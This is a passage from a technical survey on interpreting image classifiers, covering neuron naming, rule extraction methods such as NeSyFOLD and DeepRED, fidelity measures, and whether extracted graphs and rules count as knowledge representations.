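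The 2026 agricultural study by Dalal and colleagues replaced objects with measured visual properties, such as edges and textures. They examined patches from five datasets with four network designs at three depths. Of 105,000 pairings of a neuron with a family of properties, 48,013 produced a description they could test on new patches. Of these descriptions, 13,164 (27.4%) met the validation standard, a statistically significant difference in activation of at least medium size.

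The average success rate was 40.2% in the middle layers and 12.0% in the deepest ones. This fits the usual view that later layers respond to more complex things than edges and textures. But the researchers asked a language model which properties were suitable and tested different ones at different depths, so the choice of properties could explain part of the gap. A network with random weights would be a useful comparison, since random filters also respond to edges and textures.

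More named neurons did not mean more reliance on the background. Networks depended heavily on context for cassava images, which had the lowest validation rate at 19.2%, and moderately for sugarcane images, which had the highest at 40.5%. An investigator can learn from a name what activates a unit, but not how much the network's answer depends on it. Researchers can still use named filters as terms in logical rules that describe how the units combine to produce an answer.

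### Saliency maps and graph explanations compared

| | Saliency map | Horta's extended graph |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Where is the evidence for this class? | Which known attributes of this image fit the wrong class? |
| Data | the network and one image | also annotated images and the attributes of each class |
| Cost | for gradient methods, about one pass forwards and one back per image | a run over many images and all the correlations, then one PageRank calculation per image |
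| Evidence of faithfulness | deletion and insertion tests, with good results for some methods | accurate attributes for many pairs, but only a weak effect when researchers edited the images |
| Reading | quick to look at, but the viewer has to guess the property | a plain sentence, limited to the listed attributes |

Grad-CAM is the better place to start when explaining a single mistake. It takes little work, has stronger evidence behind it, and can reveal a cause that nobody thought to list, such as the branches behind a bird. An attribution graph would also trace the path through the network, but it would take much more work.

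Sentences are more useful than saliency maps when there are many mistakes, because a program can count how often "blue upperparts" appears in the explanations of misclassified albatross images, whereas a person has to interpret each saliency map. The count is useful only if the explanations are faithful to the network, which nobody has yet shown for Horta's method.

An investigator could also use one explanation to check the other. Suppose a saliency map marked the albatross's back and the graph attributed the mistake to blue upperparts. The investigator could test both by recolouring only the back and running the photograph through the network again. If the network still classified the bird as a blue jay, the colour of the back was probably not the main cause.

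## Extracting logical rules

A logical rule gives conditions under which a network produces a particular answer, such as "if the bathtub filter is active and the bed filter is not, the answer is bathroom". A single image can disprove such a rule, but not a community or a class hierarchy. Researchers were extracting rules long before anyone built a co-activation graph, so they have had more time to learn what makes an extracted description good or bad.

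### Three strategies

Decompositional methods derive a rule for each unit from its weights and activations, then combine the rules. For example, a unit might have three inputs, *a*, *b* and *c*, each either 1 (true) or 0 (false). Every input has a weight of 2, the bias is −3, and the unit is active when the weighted sum of its inputs plus the bias is above zero.

| Number of true inputs | Total | Unit |
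|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | inactive |
| 1 | −1 | inactive |
| 2 | 1 | active |
| 3 | 3 | active |

The unit's rule is "at least 2 of *a*, *b* and *c*", which is an M-of-N rule, the form that Towell and Shavlik used for KBANN. Covering the same unit with ordinary rules would take three: *a* and *b*, *a* and *c*, *b* and *c*. The number of ordinary rules grows quickly with more inputs, and "at least 10 of 20" replaces 184,756 of them.

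Trained weights rarely follow such a simple pattern. If the weights were 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 0.1, Towell and Shavlik's method would group the first three, replace each with their average, and drop the fourth input because it can never change whether the unit is active. This suits KBANN, where the links that come from one rule start with similar weights. There is no reason to expect the clothing classifier's weights to fall into groups, so averaging them could change its classifications.

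Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its outputs. For the example unit, testing all eight combinations of inputs would reveal the rule. *Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives TREPAN as an example of these methods. Mark Craven and Shavlik developed TREPAN in the 1990s to build a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of tests. When too few training examples reach a branch of the tree, TREPAN generates new inputs and has the network classify them. The approach works on any classifier, but it reveals nothing about the hidden units. It is also awkward for images, because the generated images may look nothing like photographs.

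Eclectic methods combine the two. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes one by Hruschka and Ebecken. It uses a genetic algorithm to cluster the hidden units' activations, then learns rules that connect the inputs to the clusters.

### Fidelity, accuracy and size

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules and the network give the same answer. Accuracy is the share on which the rules give the correct answer. Suppose a network has to tell shirts from coats in 100 images and gets 70 right, and two researchers each extract a set of rules:

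| Rule set | Correct answers | Same answer as the network |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 100 |
| Second | 95 | 75 |

The first set is faithful to the network, so it repeats all 30 of its mistakes. The second is right on the 70 images that the network got right and on 25 of the 30 that it got wrong. The second set is the better classifier, but it explains poorly why this network confuses shirts with coats.

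High fidelity can be almost automatic when a network is accurate. If the network is right on a share *a* of the images and the rules on a share *b*, then

a + b − 1 ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − |a − b|

The clothing classifier is right about 97% of the time, so any rules with the same accuracy would agree with it on at least 94% of images, even if they used completely different evidence. Fidelity on the network's mistakes is more informative than overall fidelity. It is 100% for the first rule set in the table and 17% for the second.

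Training a rule learner on the network's outputs favours fidelity to the network, while training it on the true labels favours accuracy. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, observes that "fidelity" in the literature often means agreement with the training data instead of with the network, so published figures can blur this difference.

The third measure is size, usually the number of rules or the total number of conditions in them.

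### Layer by layer

*Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes Sato and Tsukimoto's CRED algorithm, which learns two sets of decision trees for a network with one hidden layer. The first set predicts the answer from the hidden units and might give the rule "if unit 4 is above 0.6, the answer is boot". The second set predicts from the inputs whether unit 4 is above 0.6. Substituting the second result into the first gives a rule that uses only the inputs.

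DeepRED repeats this for every layer of a deep network, describing each layer in terms of the one before. Substituting these descriptions into one another can multiply the number of rules very quickly. Suppose three rules with two conditions each describe an answer, and each condition needs three such rules about the layer before. One substitution gives 27 rules, a second gives 2,187, and a third gives about 14 million, before duplicates and contradictions are removed. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) describes a successor, REM-D, which merges rules as soon as it generates them. REM-D's running time can still grow exponentially with the depth of the network.

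ECLAIRE avoids the chain of substitutions by using the hidden layers in parallel. It builds a classifier from each layer, then combines the classifiers into one rule set. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced the method, reports that it runs in polynomial time. On six tasks, it produced fewer rules than earlier decompositional methods and used orders of magnitude less computation, and its rules were more accurate and more faithful. However, the final rules no longer show how conditions in one layer lead to those in the next.

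Neither method suits the clothing classifier well. *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (2022) describes DeepRED as unsuitable for image classification because it requires too much computation with so many inputs. Even a method that required little computation would produce rules about pixels, and a condition such as "pixel 300 is above 0.4 and pixel 412 is below 0.1" means nothing to a reader.

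### NeSyFOLD

Rules about images become readable if their conditions refer to filters in a late layer. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) extracts such rules from a VGG-16 network.

To make the table, they run every training image through the network and reduce each feature map in the last convolutional layer to its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values. Horta uses the average instead, which is the same for a 7 by 7 map with a single activation of 4.9 as for one with 0.1 everywhere. The norms of these maps are 4.9 and 0.7.

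A filter counts as active on an image if its norm exceeds

θ = 0.6 · mean + 0.7 · standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the filter's norms over all the images. A filter with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 has a threshold of 8.8, so even a slightly below-average response can count as active. The result is a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each image and a column for each filter.

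The program FOLD-SE-M turns the table into rules with exceptions. It first looks for conditions that cover many images of a class and few other images. To find the exceptions, it then swaps the two groups and looks for conditions that pick out the images it covered wrongly.

Suppose filter 54 is active on 90 of 100 bathrooms and 30 of 100 bedrooms. The rule "if filter 54 is active, the answer is bathroom" would be wrong for 30 images. If filter 3 is active on 28 of those bedrooms and only one of the 90 bathrooms, adding "unless filter 3 is active" makes the rule right for 89 images and wrong for two. One setting limits how many images the first part of a rule may get wrong for each one it gets right, and another sets the minimum number of images a rule must cover.

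Padalkar and colleagues name each filter by comparing its strongest responses with objects that people have outlined, much as network dissection does. The rule might then become "bathroom if bathtub and not bed". A filter can receive several names if their scores are close. Fidelity doesn't measure whether these names are right, because renaming the filters doesn't change the rules' outputs.

The rules classify new images in place of all the layers after the last convolutional one. A separate program can list the rules and conditions that led to each answer.

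Padalkar and colleagues tested NeSyFOLD on photographs of scenes and on 43 kinds of traffic sign. The network itself correctly classified 97% of images when distinguishing only bathrooms from bedrooms, 70% with ten kinds of room, and 98% for the traffic signs. The rules' fidelity and accuracy generally fell as the number of classes rose, and were poor for the ten rooms. The researchers attribute this partly to converting the filters' outputs to ones and zeros, which discards more information when more classes depend on the same filters.

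The rules for the ten rooms come only from the 10% of images in each class on which the network was most confident. This gives the learner cleaner examples but removes most of the cases in which the network is uncertain or wrong. The rules are therefore least likely to describe the network's behaviour in these cases, which an investigator would most want to understand.

NeSyFOLD was more accurate and more faithful than ERIC, and its rule sets were significantly smaller. ERIC is an earlier system that extracts rules from filters with a method similar to a decision tree. The comparison is not fully controlled, because each system's rules were extracted from a different trained network. ERIC's code is proprietary, so Padalkar and colleagues took its results from earlier papers, which don't report fidelity on two of the scene datasets.

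To shrink the rule sets further, the researchers retrained the networks so that each class relied on a few strongly active filters. The rules became much shorter without losing accuracy or fidelity, but they describe the retrained networks rather than the original ones.

Counting conditions can also make the rules look simpler than they are, because FOLD-SE-M's rules form an ordered list and the first one whose conditions hold decides the answer. The tenth rule applies only if the conditions of the first nine don't hold, so a person who reads it alone could misunderstand when it applies.

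### Rules from vision transformers

An image Transformer has no filters that each respond to a pattern in one place, so there is no obvious set of units to use as conditions. Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, create one. They replace the Transformer's final classification layer with a new layer and train it to meet three goals:

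- images of the same class should produce similar patterns of activation
- each activation should be close to 0 or 1
- few units should be active on any one image

After training, Padalkar and Gupta round the activations to ones and zeros and pass the resulting table to FOLD-SE-M. They report an average accuracy gain of 5.14% over the standard Transformer, whereas earlier systems usually lost accuracy when they switched to rules.

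The gain may come from the new training, which separates the classes before FOLD-SE-M is applied. The training may also explain why the rules are short, since it encourages each unit to be active mainly for one class. In the extreme case, a rule would reduce to "if the bathroom unit is active, the answer is bathroom". Such a rule is compact and accurate, but it leaves out how the network activates the bathroom unit, which is the part worth explaining. The rules also don't explain the original Transformer, whose classification layer has been removed.

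### Concepts, relations and rules

In his thesis *Understanding Deep Representations in CNNs from Concepts to Relations to Rules*, supervised by Mileo, Ferreira dos Santos (2025) tries to connect extracted concepts to both a knowledge graph and a rule learner. He studies networks that classify images from CIFAR-10 and Action40, a dataset of 40 everyday actions such as riding a bike.

He first uses network dissection to name filters and a linear classifier to find which concepts matter for each class. He then looks up pairs of concepts in a commonsense knowledge graph, which might contain a relation such as "wheel is part of car". To test whether the network has learned the relation, he feeds it cropped photographs that show the relation and checks whether the filters for both concepts are active.

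For a ResNet-152 on Action40, this gave 2,495 distinct relations between concepts from individual images and 339 between concepts for whole classes. The class "fixing a car" had more than 40 image-level relations, including "wheel is part of a car", but no class-level ones. However, two active filters suggest only that the network has detected a wheel and a car, not that it represents the wheel as part of the car. A photograph of a spare wheel next to a car might activate the same filters.

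For the rule-learning experiment, Ferreira dos Santos asks GPT-4 for typical features, surroundings and broader categories of each class, rather than using these relations. CLIP-Dissect then matches the resulting phrases to units, and each image is described by its ten strongest concepts.

He passes these descriptions to FastLAS, a program for inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples and some background knowledge. FastLAS minimises

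score = length of the rules + penalties for the examples they get wrong

For example, FastLAS would prefer rules of length 9 with penalties of 2, which score 11, to rules of length 3 with penalties of 10, which score 13. It could produce a rule for "riding a bike" with the conditions "gloves" and "body strength".

The table compares the rules' accuracy with that of two other methods. A concept bottleneck is a network with a layer of named concepts just before the answer. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on Action40.

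| Method | CIFAR-10, 100 examples | CIFAR-10, 4,000 examples | Action40, 100 examples | Action40, 4,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted rules | 5.8% | 20.6% | 1.9% | 9.3% |
| Concept bottleneck (ResNet-152) | 42.6% | 89.7% | 3.8% | 5.5% |
| Linear classifier on concepts | 54.9% | 67.5% | 42.5% | 71.8% |

Ferreira dos Santos acknowledges that the rules are not accurate enough. They beat the concept bottleneck on Action40 with 4,000 examples, but the bottleneck scores 5.5% there and a linear classifier reaches 71.8%, so the bottleneck was probably barely working. The rules can also return no class or several, and he counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the first five.

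He attributes much of the problem to the concepts. "Shaped object" appeared in almost every Action40 class, so it didn't help distinguish them, and the concepts for "watching TV" included "fresh vegetables" and "clean dishes". FastLAS produced 65 rules for "riding a bike" alone. Some of their conditions made sense, such as "a tire" and "a sidewalk", but the rules didn't work well on new images.

The rules also describe the network poorly. FastLAS learned them from the true classes instead of the network's predictions, and Ferreira dos Santos measured their accuracy rather than their fidelity to the network. If the network classified 90% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, rules with an accuracy of 20.6% could match its predictions on at most about 31% of the images.

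Even with better concepts, rules can be hard to learn when there are many classes. *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks* (2023) found that FastLAS, a symbolic rule learner, failed to learn on tasks with 200 classes. The paper's alternative, a small neural network whose layers imitate "and" and "or", scaled better.

### Networks designed to be read as formulas

Extraction would be exact if every unit computed a logical operation in the first place. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, trains networks of this kind. They use Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1:

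- not *x* = 1 − x
- *x* and *y* = max(0, x + y − 1)
- *x* or *y* = min(1, x + y)

A unit that adds its weighted inputs and a bias, then limits the result to the range 0 to 1, can compute these operations exactly. With three inputs of weight 1, a bias of −2 gives "*a* and *b* and *c*", and a bias of 0 gives "*a* or *b* or *c*". Changing an input's weight to −1 and adding 1 to the bias negates that input. Once training has pushed every weight to −1, 0 or 1, a program can read the formula from the network one unit at a time.

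Some units still match neither a plain "and" nor a plain "or". In the same example, a bias of −1 gives "at least 2 of 3". Leandro's procedure splits such a unit into two-input units and keeps the closest match. The closest match it could produce here is a formula such as "(*a* and *b*) or *c*", which is wrong for one of the eight combinations of true and false inputs. A network can represent the condition exactly, but it needs several units.

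Leandro also adds shortcut connections like those in a ResNet to allow deeper networks. The units that merge a shortcut with the main path always compute an "and" or an "or" if their biases are suitable whole numbers, but the units between the merges are not guaranteed to do so.

On MONK-3, a standard test problem about classifying simple robots, one network gave the formula "not (body shape or jacket colour)" and had an accuracy of 97.2%. Leandro says that this formula captures the true rule, but it is probably only the larger part of the rule, even if it matches the network exactly. In the usual statement of the problem, a robot belongs to the class if its jacket is not blue and its body is not octagonal, or if its jacket is green and it holds a sword. Of the 432 possible robots, 12 meet only the second condition, and misclassifying exactly those 12 would give an accuracy of 97.2%.

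A formula that matches a network exactly in Łukasiewicz logic may also give different answers with ordinary true and false values. If two inputs are both 0.6, their Łukasiewicz "and" is 0.2, which rounds to false, but rounding the inputs first makes both of them true, so the result is true. Bizzaro and Daniele (2025), in *Logic of Hypotheses*, avoid this by using Gödel logic, where "and" is the smaller value and "or" is the larger. The "and" of 0.6 and 0.6 is then 0.6, and the result is true whether rounding comes before or after. The order of rounding doesn't matter for any formula, as long as no value is exactly 0.5, so turning the trained model into ordinary logic never changes its answers. Training with Gödel logic easily gets stuck on poor formulas, however, so Bizzaro and Daniele add random noise to help it escape.

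Both approaches restrict what the network can compute, and neither can explain an existing network. Leandro's experiments use six small data tables with named columns. For an image, another network would first have to turn pixels into named inputs, and that network would still need an explanation.

Gamal El-Din and colleagues train a smaller network to imitate an existing one, using activation functions that divide naturally into ranges. They turn these ranges into rules, which lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. Their main aim is to run the result on cheap hardware, and a good imitation is enough for that. However, the rules explain the original network only as well as the smaller one imitates it.

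### Checking a rule against the network

Fidelity on a test set is an estimate from a sample. If a rule set agreed with the network on all 10,000 test images, the true rate of disagreement on similar images would probably be below 0.03%. The rules could still disagree with the network on an unusual image, which could matter in a safety-critical system.

Wurm asks how hard it is to prove that a rule of the form "if the input meets condition φ, the output meets condition ψ" holds for every possible input. The problem is co-NP-complete for networks whose units set negative sums to zero. One counterexample refutes a false rule and can be checked quickly. But no known method quickly confirms true rules for all networks, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

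The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*", and the task is to find values that satisfy all of them. Wurm builds a network with a unit for each clause, and the network's output reaches 1 only if the input satisfies every clause. The rule "the output is always below 1" is then true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast way to check any rule would therefore also be a fast way to solve all such puzzles, which is known to be a hard problem.

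Checking a rule is hard because the number of combinations of active and inactive units can double with each extra unit. Once these states are fixed, the network is linear and the check is easy. M-of-N rules are compact, but checking them is in the same complexity class as checking simpler rules.

This result concerns the worst case, and a particular small network may be easy to check. A more basic problem for image classifiers is that Wurm's conditions are inequalities on the inputs. "The image contains a bathtub" has no such definition, so nobody can prove a rule about bathtubs for every possible picture. A researcher could try to prove the rule stated in terms of filter 54, but that would not show that the filter detects bathtubs.

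Wurm also considers whether a set of rules is consistent and whether it determines an answer for every input. Proving either can be at least as hard as checking a single rule. Ferreira dos Santos's rules are inconsistent when they return several classes for an input, and they leave it without an answer when they return none. An ordered list such as NeSyFOLD's avoids contradictions because only the first matching rule applies.

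### Rules compared with graphs

A co-activation graph might show that filter 54 has a strong edge to "bathroom" and a weaker one to "kitchen". It doesn't show which answer the network gives when the filter is active, so no single image can contradict the graph. NeSyFOLD's rule gives a specific answer, so a researcher can count how often it is wrong. The rule can also include conditions such as "not bed", which Horta's graphs leave out because they exclude negative correlations.

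The graph has nodes from many layers, while NeSyFOLD uses only the filters in the last convolutional layer that help its rules. If two filters respond to bathtubs, its rule learner may include one and ignore the other, although the network uses both. The graph would probably show an edge between them.

NeSyFOLD's rules also share a weakness with the graph. FOLD-SE-M learns the rules from filters and classes that occur together, so a rule can predict the network's output very well from a filter that the network hardly uses. A researcher could test for this by ablation, switching off filter 54 on images of bathrooms and checking whether the network still classifies them as bathrooms. If it does, switching off the filter's closest neighbours in the graph as well would help to distinguish a filter that has a substitute from one that the network hardly uses.

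## Deciding whether the result is a knowledge representation

A co-activation graph and a knowledge graph both have nodes and edges, and the same database software can store either. But a program can use a knowledge graph to infer that an ankle boot is footwear, while a co-activation graph supports few conclusions beyond the correlations it records.

*What is a Knowledge Representation?* (Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits, 1993) distinguishes a semantic net, an early kind of knowledge graph, from a graph in general, which is only a data structure. A semantic net corresponds to something in the world, and this limits its shape. Although a graph can contain any loop, a net of family relations can't contain a loop of parent links, because nobody is their own ancestor.

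### What a representation needs

Knowledge representation is the branch of AI that studies how to write down knowledge so that a computer can reason with it. According to Hayes, in *Knowledge Representation*, a formalism needs a precise syntax, a useful semantics and an inference procedure that a computer can run in reasonable time. In plainer terms, it needs:

- symbols that denote something
- statements that can be true or false
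- rules for deriving further statements

*Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2025) adds that a grammar should let symbols combine in a potentially unlimited number of ways, and that the combinations should have meanings too. "Dog" and "a dog is an animal" both meet these requirements, but lists of numbers usually don't, although numbers are also symbols. For example, no single number in the vectors Horta used to build his class hierarchies stands for anything, and two vectors don't combine into a longer statement.

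A representation also stands for something, so we have to identify what that is. The node "sandal" in a co-activation graph denotes an output unit, while the entry "sandal" in WordNet denotes a kind of shoe, so a statement that is true of the unit can be false of the shoe.

The rules of inference don't have to be those of traditional logic, which allows only conclusions that must be true if the premises are. Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits also accept representations that allow plausible guesses, such as a human expert's, even if the representations' designers can specify the allowed inferences only approximately. Hayes gives the example of concluding that an elephant is a mammal, then withdrawing the conclusion on learning that it is a toy. NeSyFOLD's rules with exceptions work similarly. For example, "bathroom if bathtub" no longer applies when there is a bed.

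### Five outputs compared

The table applies these requirements to the main outputs of the methods described so far. A rule set has no nodes or edges, so its row describes the terms and rules instead.

| Output | What a node denotes | What an edge asserts | What one can infer | Can it go back into a network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-activation graph | a unit or output class | two units' activations correlate over a set of inputs | usually nothing certain about other pairs | no established method |
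| Taxonomy | a class or category | one is a kind of the other | a member of a class belongs to every category above it | yes, as extra training labels or penalties |
| Graph linked to a knowledge base | a unit, image, class or attribute | depends on the edge: a correlation, an unusually high activation, or a fact such as "is brown" | facts about a species by lookup; attributes of an image only as a guess | the facts can, as rules; the correlations have no established method |
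| Rule set | a named filter or a class | if the conditions hold, the answer is this class | the answer for a new image | yes, as initial weights, penalties or a teacher |
| Attribution graph | a feature, token, error or possible output, for one input | the source contributed this amount to the target | how contributions add up for that input, and what an intervention might do | not directly, though it can show which features to change |

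The taxonomy and the rule set meet all three requirements, even if many of their statements are false. A taxonomy that puts plants under amphibians is a bad representation, but a program can still reason with it. The rule set can express more than the taxonomy, for example that a room with a bed is not a bathroom.

The linked graph is harder to classify because some of its nodes refer to the network and others to real birds. In Horta's bird graph, the class "albatross" is a unit that the network may activate for the wrong bird, while the species "albatross" in WhatBird is a real bird with brown feathers. An edge joins the two, so a path from a unit to an attribute starts with a claim about the network and ends with a claim about birds. The path doesn't guarantee that the network represents albatrosses as brown.

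The edges of an attribution graph have precise meanings, and their contributions add up exactly in the local replacement model. But the graph covers one prompt, so "Dallas contributed to Texas" is not a general rule about Dallas.

### Why correlations don't form chains

If an ankle boot is a kind of boot and a boot is a kind of footwear, then an ankle boot is a kind of footwear. Correlation doesn't work this way. Suppose three units rank four inputs as follows, from lowest activation (1) to highest (4):

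| Unit | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Spearman's correlation is 0.8 for A and B, 0.6 for B and C, and exactly 0 for A and C. With Horta's threshold of 0.3, the graph would join A to B and B to C, but not A to C.

Two correlations do set a lower limit for the third:

r(A, C) ≥ r(A, B) · r(B, C) − √[(1 − r(A, B)²)(1 − r(B, C)²)]

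If the first two correlations are both 0.3, the third can be as low as −0.82. If they are both 0.7, it can still be slightly negative. When the first two are equal, the third is certain to be above the threshold only if they exceed about 0.81. A program could therefore draw some conclusions from very strong edges but none from a chain of weak ones.

The graph allows looser inferences. In the clothing classifier, the network tended to confuse pairs of classes more often when they shared many neighbours, so someone could use the graph to guess which mistakes the network will make. Under the broader standard of Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits, a graph with such a rule stated could count as a weak representation of the network. Without the rule, it is a set of measurements that someone might use to build one. Mileo also wants to combine the graph with probabilistic logical rules, because she thinks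 they capture causes and uncertainty better.

### When a network encodes a statement

*Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* approaches the problem from the other direction and defines what it means for a network to encode a set of statements. It builds on *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-Symbolic Computing* (2022). The set of statements is a knowledge base, L. An interpretation says which symbols are true and which are false, and an interpretation that makes every statement in L true is called a model of L. (This is the logician's use of "model", not a trained AI model.)

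The definition has three parts:

1. An encoding map, i, translates each state of the network into a set of interpretations.
2. The stable states are those the network settles into. For an ordinary classifier, they are its pairs of inputs and outputs.
3. An aggregation function, Agg, combines the interpretations from all the stable states into one set, M(N).

If M(L) is the set of all models of L, the network is a "neural model" of L when M(N) isn't empty and lies entirely inside M(L):

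∅ ⊂ M(N) ⊆ M(L)

It is a "semantic encoding" of L if it also implies nothing that L doesn't. In practice, this usually means that M(N) and M(L) are the same.

For example, let L contain only "if it is a sandal, it is footwear". A network has two units, *s* for sandal and *f* for footwear, each either 0 or 1. The encoding map maps 1 to true, and the aggregation function collects all the interpretations. L excludes only the state (1, 0), a sandal that isn't footwear. The three networks below all leave *s* unchanged but update *f* differently.

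| Network | *f* becomes 1 if | Stable states (*s*, *f*) | Relation to L |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | *s* or *f* is 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | semantic encoding |
| Second | *s* is 1 | (0, 0), (1, 1) | neural model only |
| Third | *f* is 1 | all four | neither |

The second network satisfies the rule but also implies that all footwear is sandals, which doesn't follow from L. The third can settle into a state that represents a sandal that isn't footwear.

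Collecting the interpretations works here because each state gives a value to every symbol. For an image classifier, one input and its output determine the values for only one image. In that case, the aggregation function keeps only the interpretations that fit every input–output pair, which leaves a single interpretation covering all the images. The same function would return nothing for the second network above, because no interpretation fits both of its stable states.

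**Fidelity.** In this framework, a fidelity measure is any score from 0 to 1 that equals 1 if and only if the network is a neural model of L. One such score is the share of interpretations in M(N) that satisfy L, which is 1 for the first two networks and 0.75 for the third.

*Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* also suggests a score based on the Hausdorff distance, the largest gap between a member of either set and the nearest member of the other. This score doesn't fit the paper's own definition of a neural model. The state (0, 1) is a model of L, but it differs in one of its two symbols from the nearest stable state of the second network. The distance and the score are therefore both 0.5, even though the network is a neural model and should score 1. The distance is a better measure of how close a network is to a semantic encoding.

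This fidelity also differs from the usual measure for extracted rules, which is how often the rules and the network give the same answer. A vague knowledge base can easily score 1 on the fidelity used here. For example, any classifier that answers with its highest-scoring class encodes "nothing is both a shirt and a coat", even before training. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that the network learned the statement from data.

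**The choice of encoding map.** If researchers can choose any encoding map, they can treat any network as encoding any knowledge. For example, the third network becomes a semantic encoding of L if we map (1, 0) to "sandal and footwear". The philosopher John Searle made a similar point about computation when he claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, given a suitable reading of its physical states. The usual reply is that the map must have a principled connection to the world or be useful to the system, but *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* acknowledges that nobody has found general conditions for a meaningful map.

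The same problem arises when researchers name hidden units. If they name a unit "bathtub" because that makes a rule sensible, they can't then use the sensible rule as evidence for the name. They need a separate test, such as the new images Dalal and colleagues collected for each proposed name. The framework gives meanings only to "visible" units, such as inputs and outputs, so it doesn't yet apply to most nodes of a co-activation graph.

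### Putting knowledge into a network

Ciatto and colleagues reviewed 132 methods for extracting symbolic knowledge and 117 for inserting it. KBANN inserts rules by choosing a network's initial weights so that the network follows them before any training. A later system, CILP, feeds the network's outputs back into its inputs so that the conclusion of one rule can trigger another, and the network runs until nothing changes. Researchers can prove that such a network encodes the rules at the start, but training may erase them.

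The other common way is to add a penalty during training for breaking the rules. Suppose a network gives an image a probability of 0.9 for "sandal" and 0.8 for "footwear". If we treat the two as independent, the probability of breaking the rule "sandals are footwear" is 0.9 · (1 − 0.8) = 0.18, so the probability of satisfying it is 0.82. A typical penalty is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce both the penalty and the ordinary prediction errors, which allows a compromise when the data contradict the rule.

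Penalties can also encourage shortcuts. For example, a network that never outputs "sandal" satisfies the rule. Images labelled as sandals would discourage that shortcut, but a network may learn subtler ones.

An expert may know only part of a rule. Bizzaro and Daniele allow for this with a "choice operator", which lists several options and lets training pick one. For example, "[strap or buckle, whichever works better] and not [sleeve or collar, whichever works better]" stands for four possible rules. The operator could be useful when an expert can only partly correct an extracted rule.

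*Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* also gives a simple estimate of when inserted knowledge helps. If a correct rule only eliminates the solutions that break it, then

new chance of the right solution = old chance / chance that a solution already satisfied the rule

Suppose 10% of training runs end in the right solution and 25% end in one that satisfies the rule. Enforcing the rule then raises the chance of the right solution to 40%. This is only a rough guide, because a new penalty can also make training harder in unpredictable ways.

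The formula implies that reinserting unchanged rules may achieve little. A new network trained on the same data would probably learn most of them anyway, so the denominator is close to 1 and most of the benefit has to come from the corrections.

### Extracting, correcting and reinserting rules

Ngan, Phelan and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Neural-Symbolic Cycle*, did all three with chest X-rays. They trained a VGG-16 network to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, using 400 images for training and 80 for validation.

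1. They extracted rules from the last convolutional layer with ERIC. The rules used five filters, and the researchers matched four of them to regions of the chest.
2. A clinician removed three of the filters. Two were associated with the right collarbone, and one had no clear meaning. The clinician added two filters for the areas where the airways and blood vessels enter the lungs.
3. They trained a "student" network, almost 90% smaller, to copy the answers of the corrected rules.

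| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original network | 96.2% |
| Extracted rules | 94.5% |
| Corrected rules | 94.8% |
| Student network | 93.8% |

The clinician therefore replaced most of the filters without lowering accuracy, but the figures for the rules may come from the training images. An accuracy of 94.5% is impossible on 80 images but matches 378 correct answers out of 400. The reported fidelity of 98.2% also fits 400 images, if the rules repeated all 15 of the network's mistakes and made seven more. Unless the figures are averages over several runs, the corrected rules classified only one more image correctly than the original rules.

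A more basic problem is that the student learns only the rules' answers, not their conditions. If both rule sets were tested on the same images, their accuracies imply that they agree on at least 89% of them. A student could therefore reproduce the corrected rules' answers and still rely on the collarbone.

Ngan and colleagues also trained students from versions of the original network that kept only some filters. With only the filters for the collarbones and the lower outer corners of the lungs, the teacher's accuracy fell to 54.8% and the student's to 53.8%, little better than guessing. This suggests that these filters weren't enough for the original network, but it doesn't show which regions a student of the corrected rules uses. Treating the lower corners as less relevant is also odd, since the fluid typically appears in the lower part of the lungs.

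Extracting rules from the student would be a more direct check. *Effective Knowledge Capturing from Multiple Teachers to Enrich Medical Image Classification* adds this step so experts can compare the student's rules with the ones it was taught. It also combines rules from several networks and experts.

Wagner (2021), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding*, proposes a way for users to correct a network without reading a whole rule set. The user queries the network in a logical language, accepts or rejects what the answers show, and turns the corrections into constraints for further training. The queries can use concepts that aren't among the network's outputs, because the method finds directions in the network's activations that represent them.

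Graph-based work had not completed this cycle when Mileo described it in 2023. She presented reinsertion as a goal, and the later co-activation studies of Transformers and reinforcement learning are about extraction. Horta's hierarchy-aware networks learned from a hierarchy, but it came from WordNet rather than from extracted knowledge that had been corrected.

Mileo also argues that knowledge loses its structure when it is inserted into a network as vectors or a penalty, as is common, so nobody can later locate a particular rule in the network. She wants explicit links from each rule to its concepts, and from each concept to the units that represent it, throughout training. No co-activation study has shown how to maintain such links.

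The extracted taxonomies are a simpler place to start. A researcher could correct the statement that a plant is a kind of amphibian, train a new network with the corrected tree, and extract a tree from that network. Comparing the result with that of a second new network, trained with the uncorrected tree, would show whether the correction made a difference.

### Asking a language model what it knows

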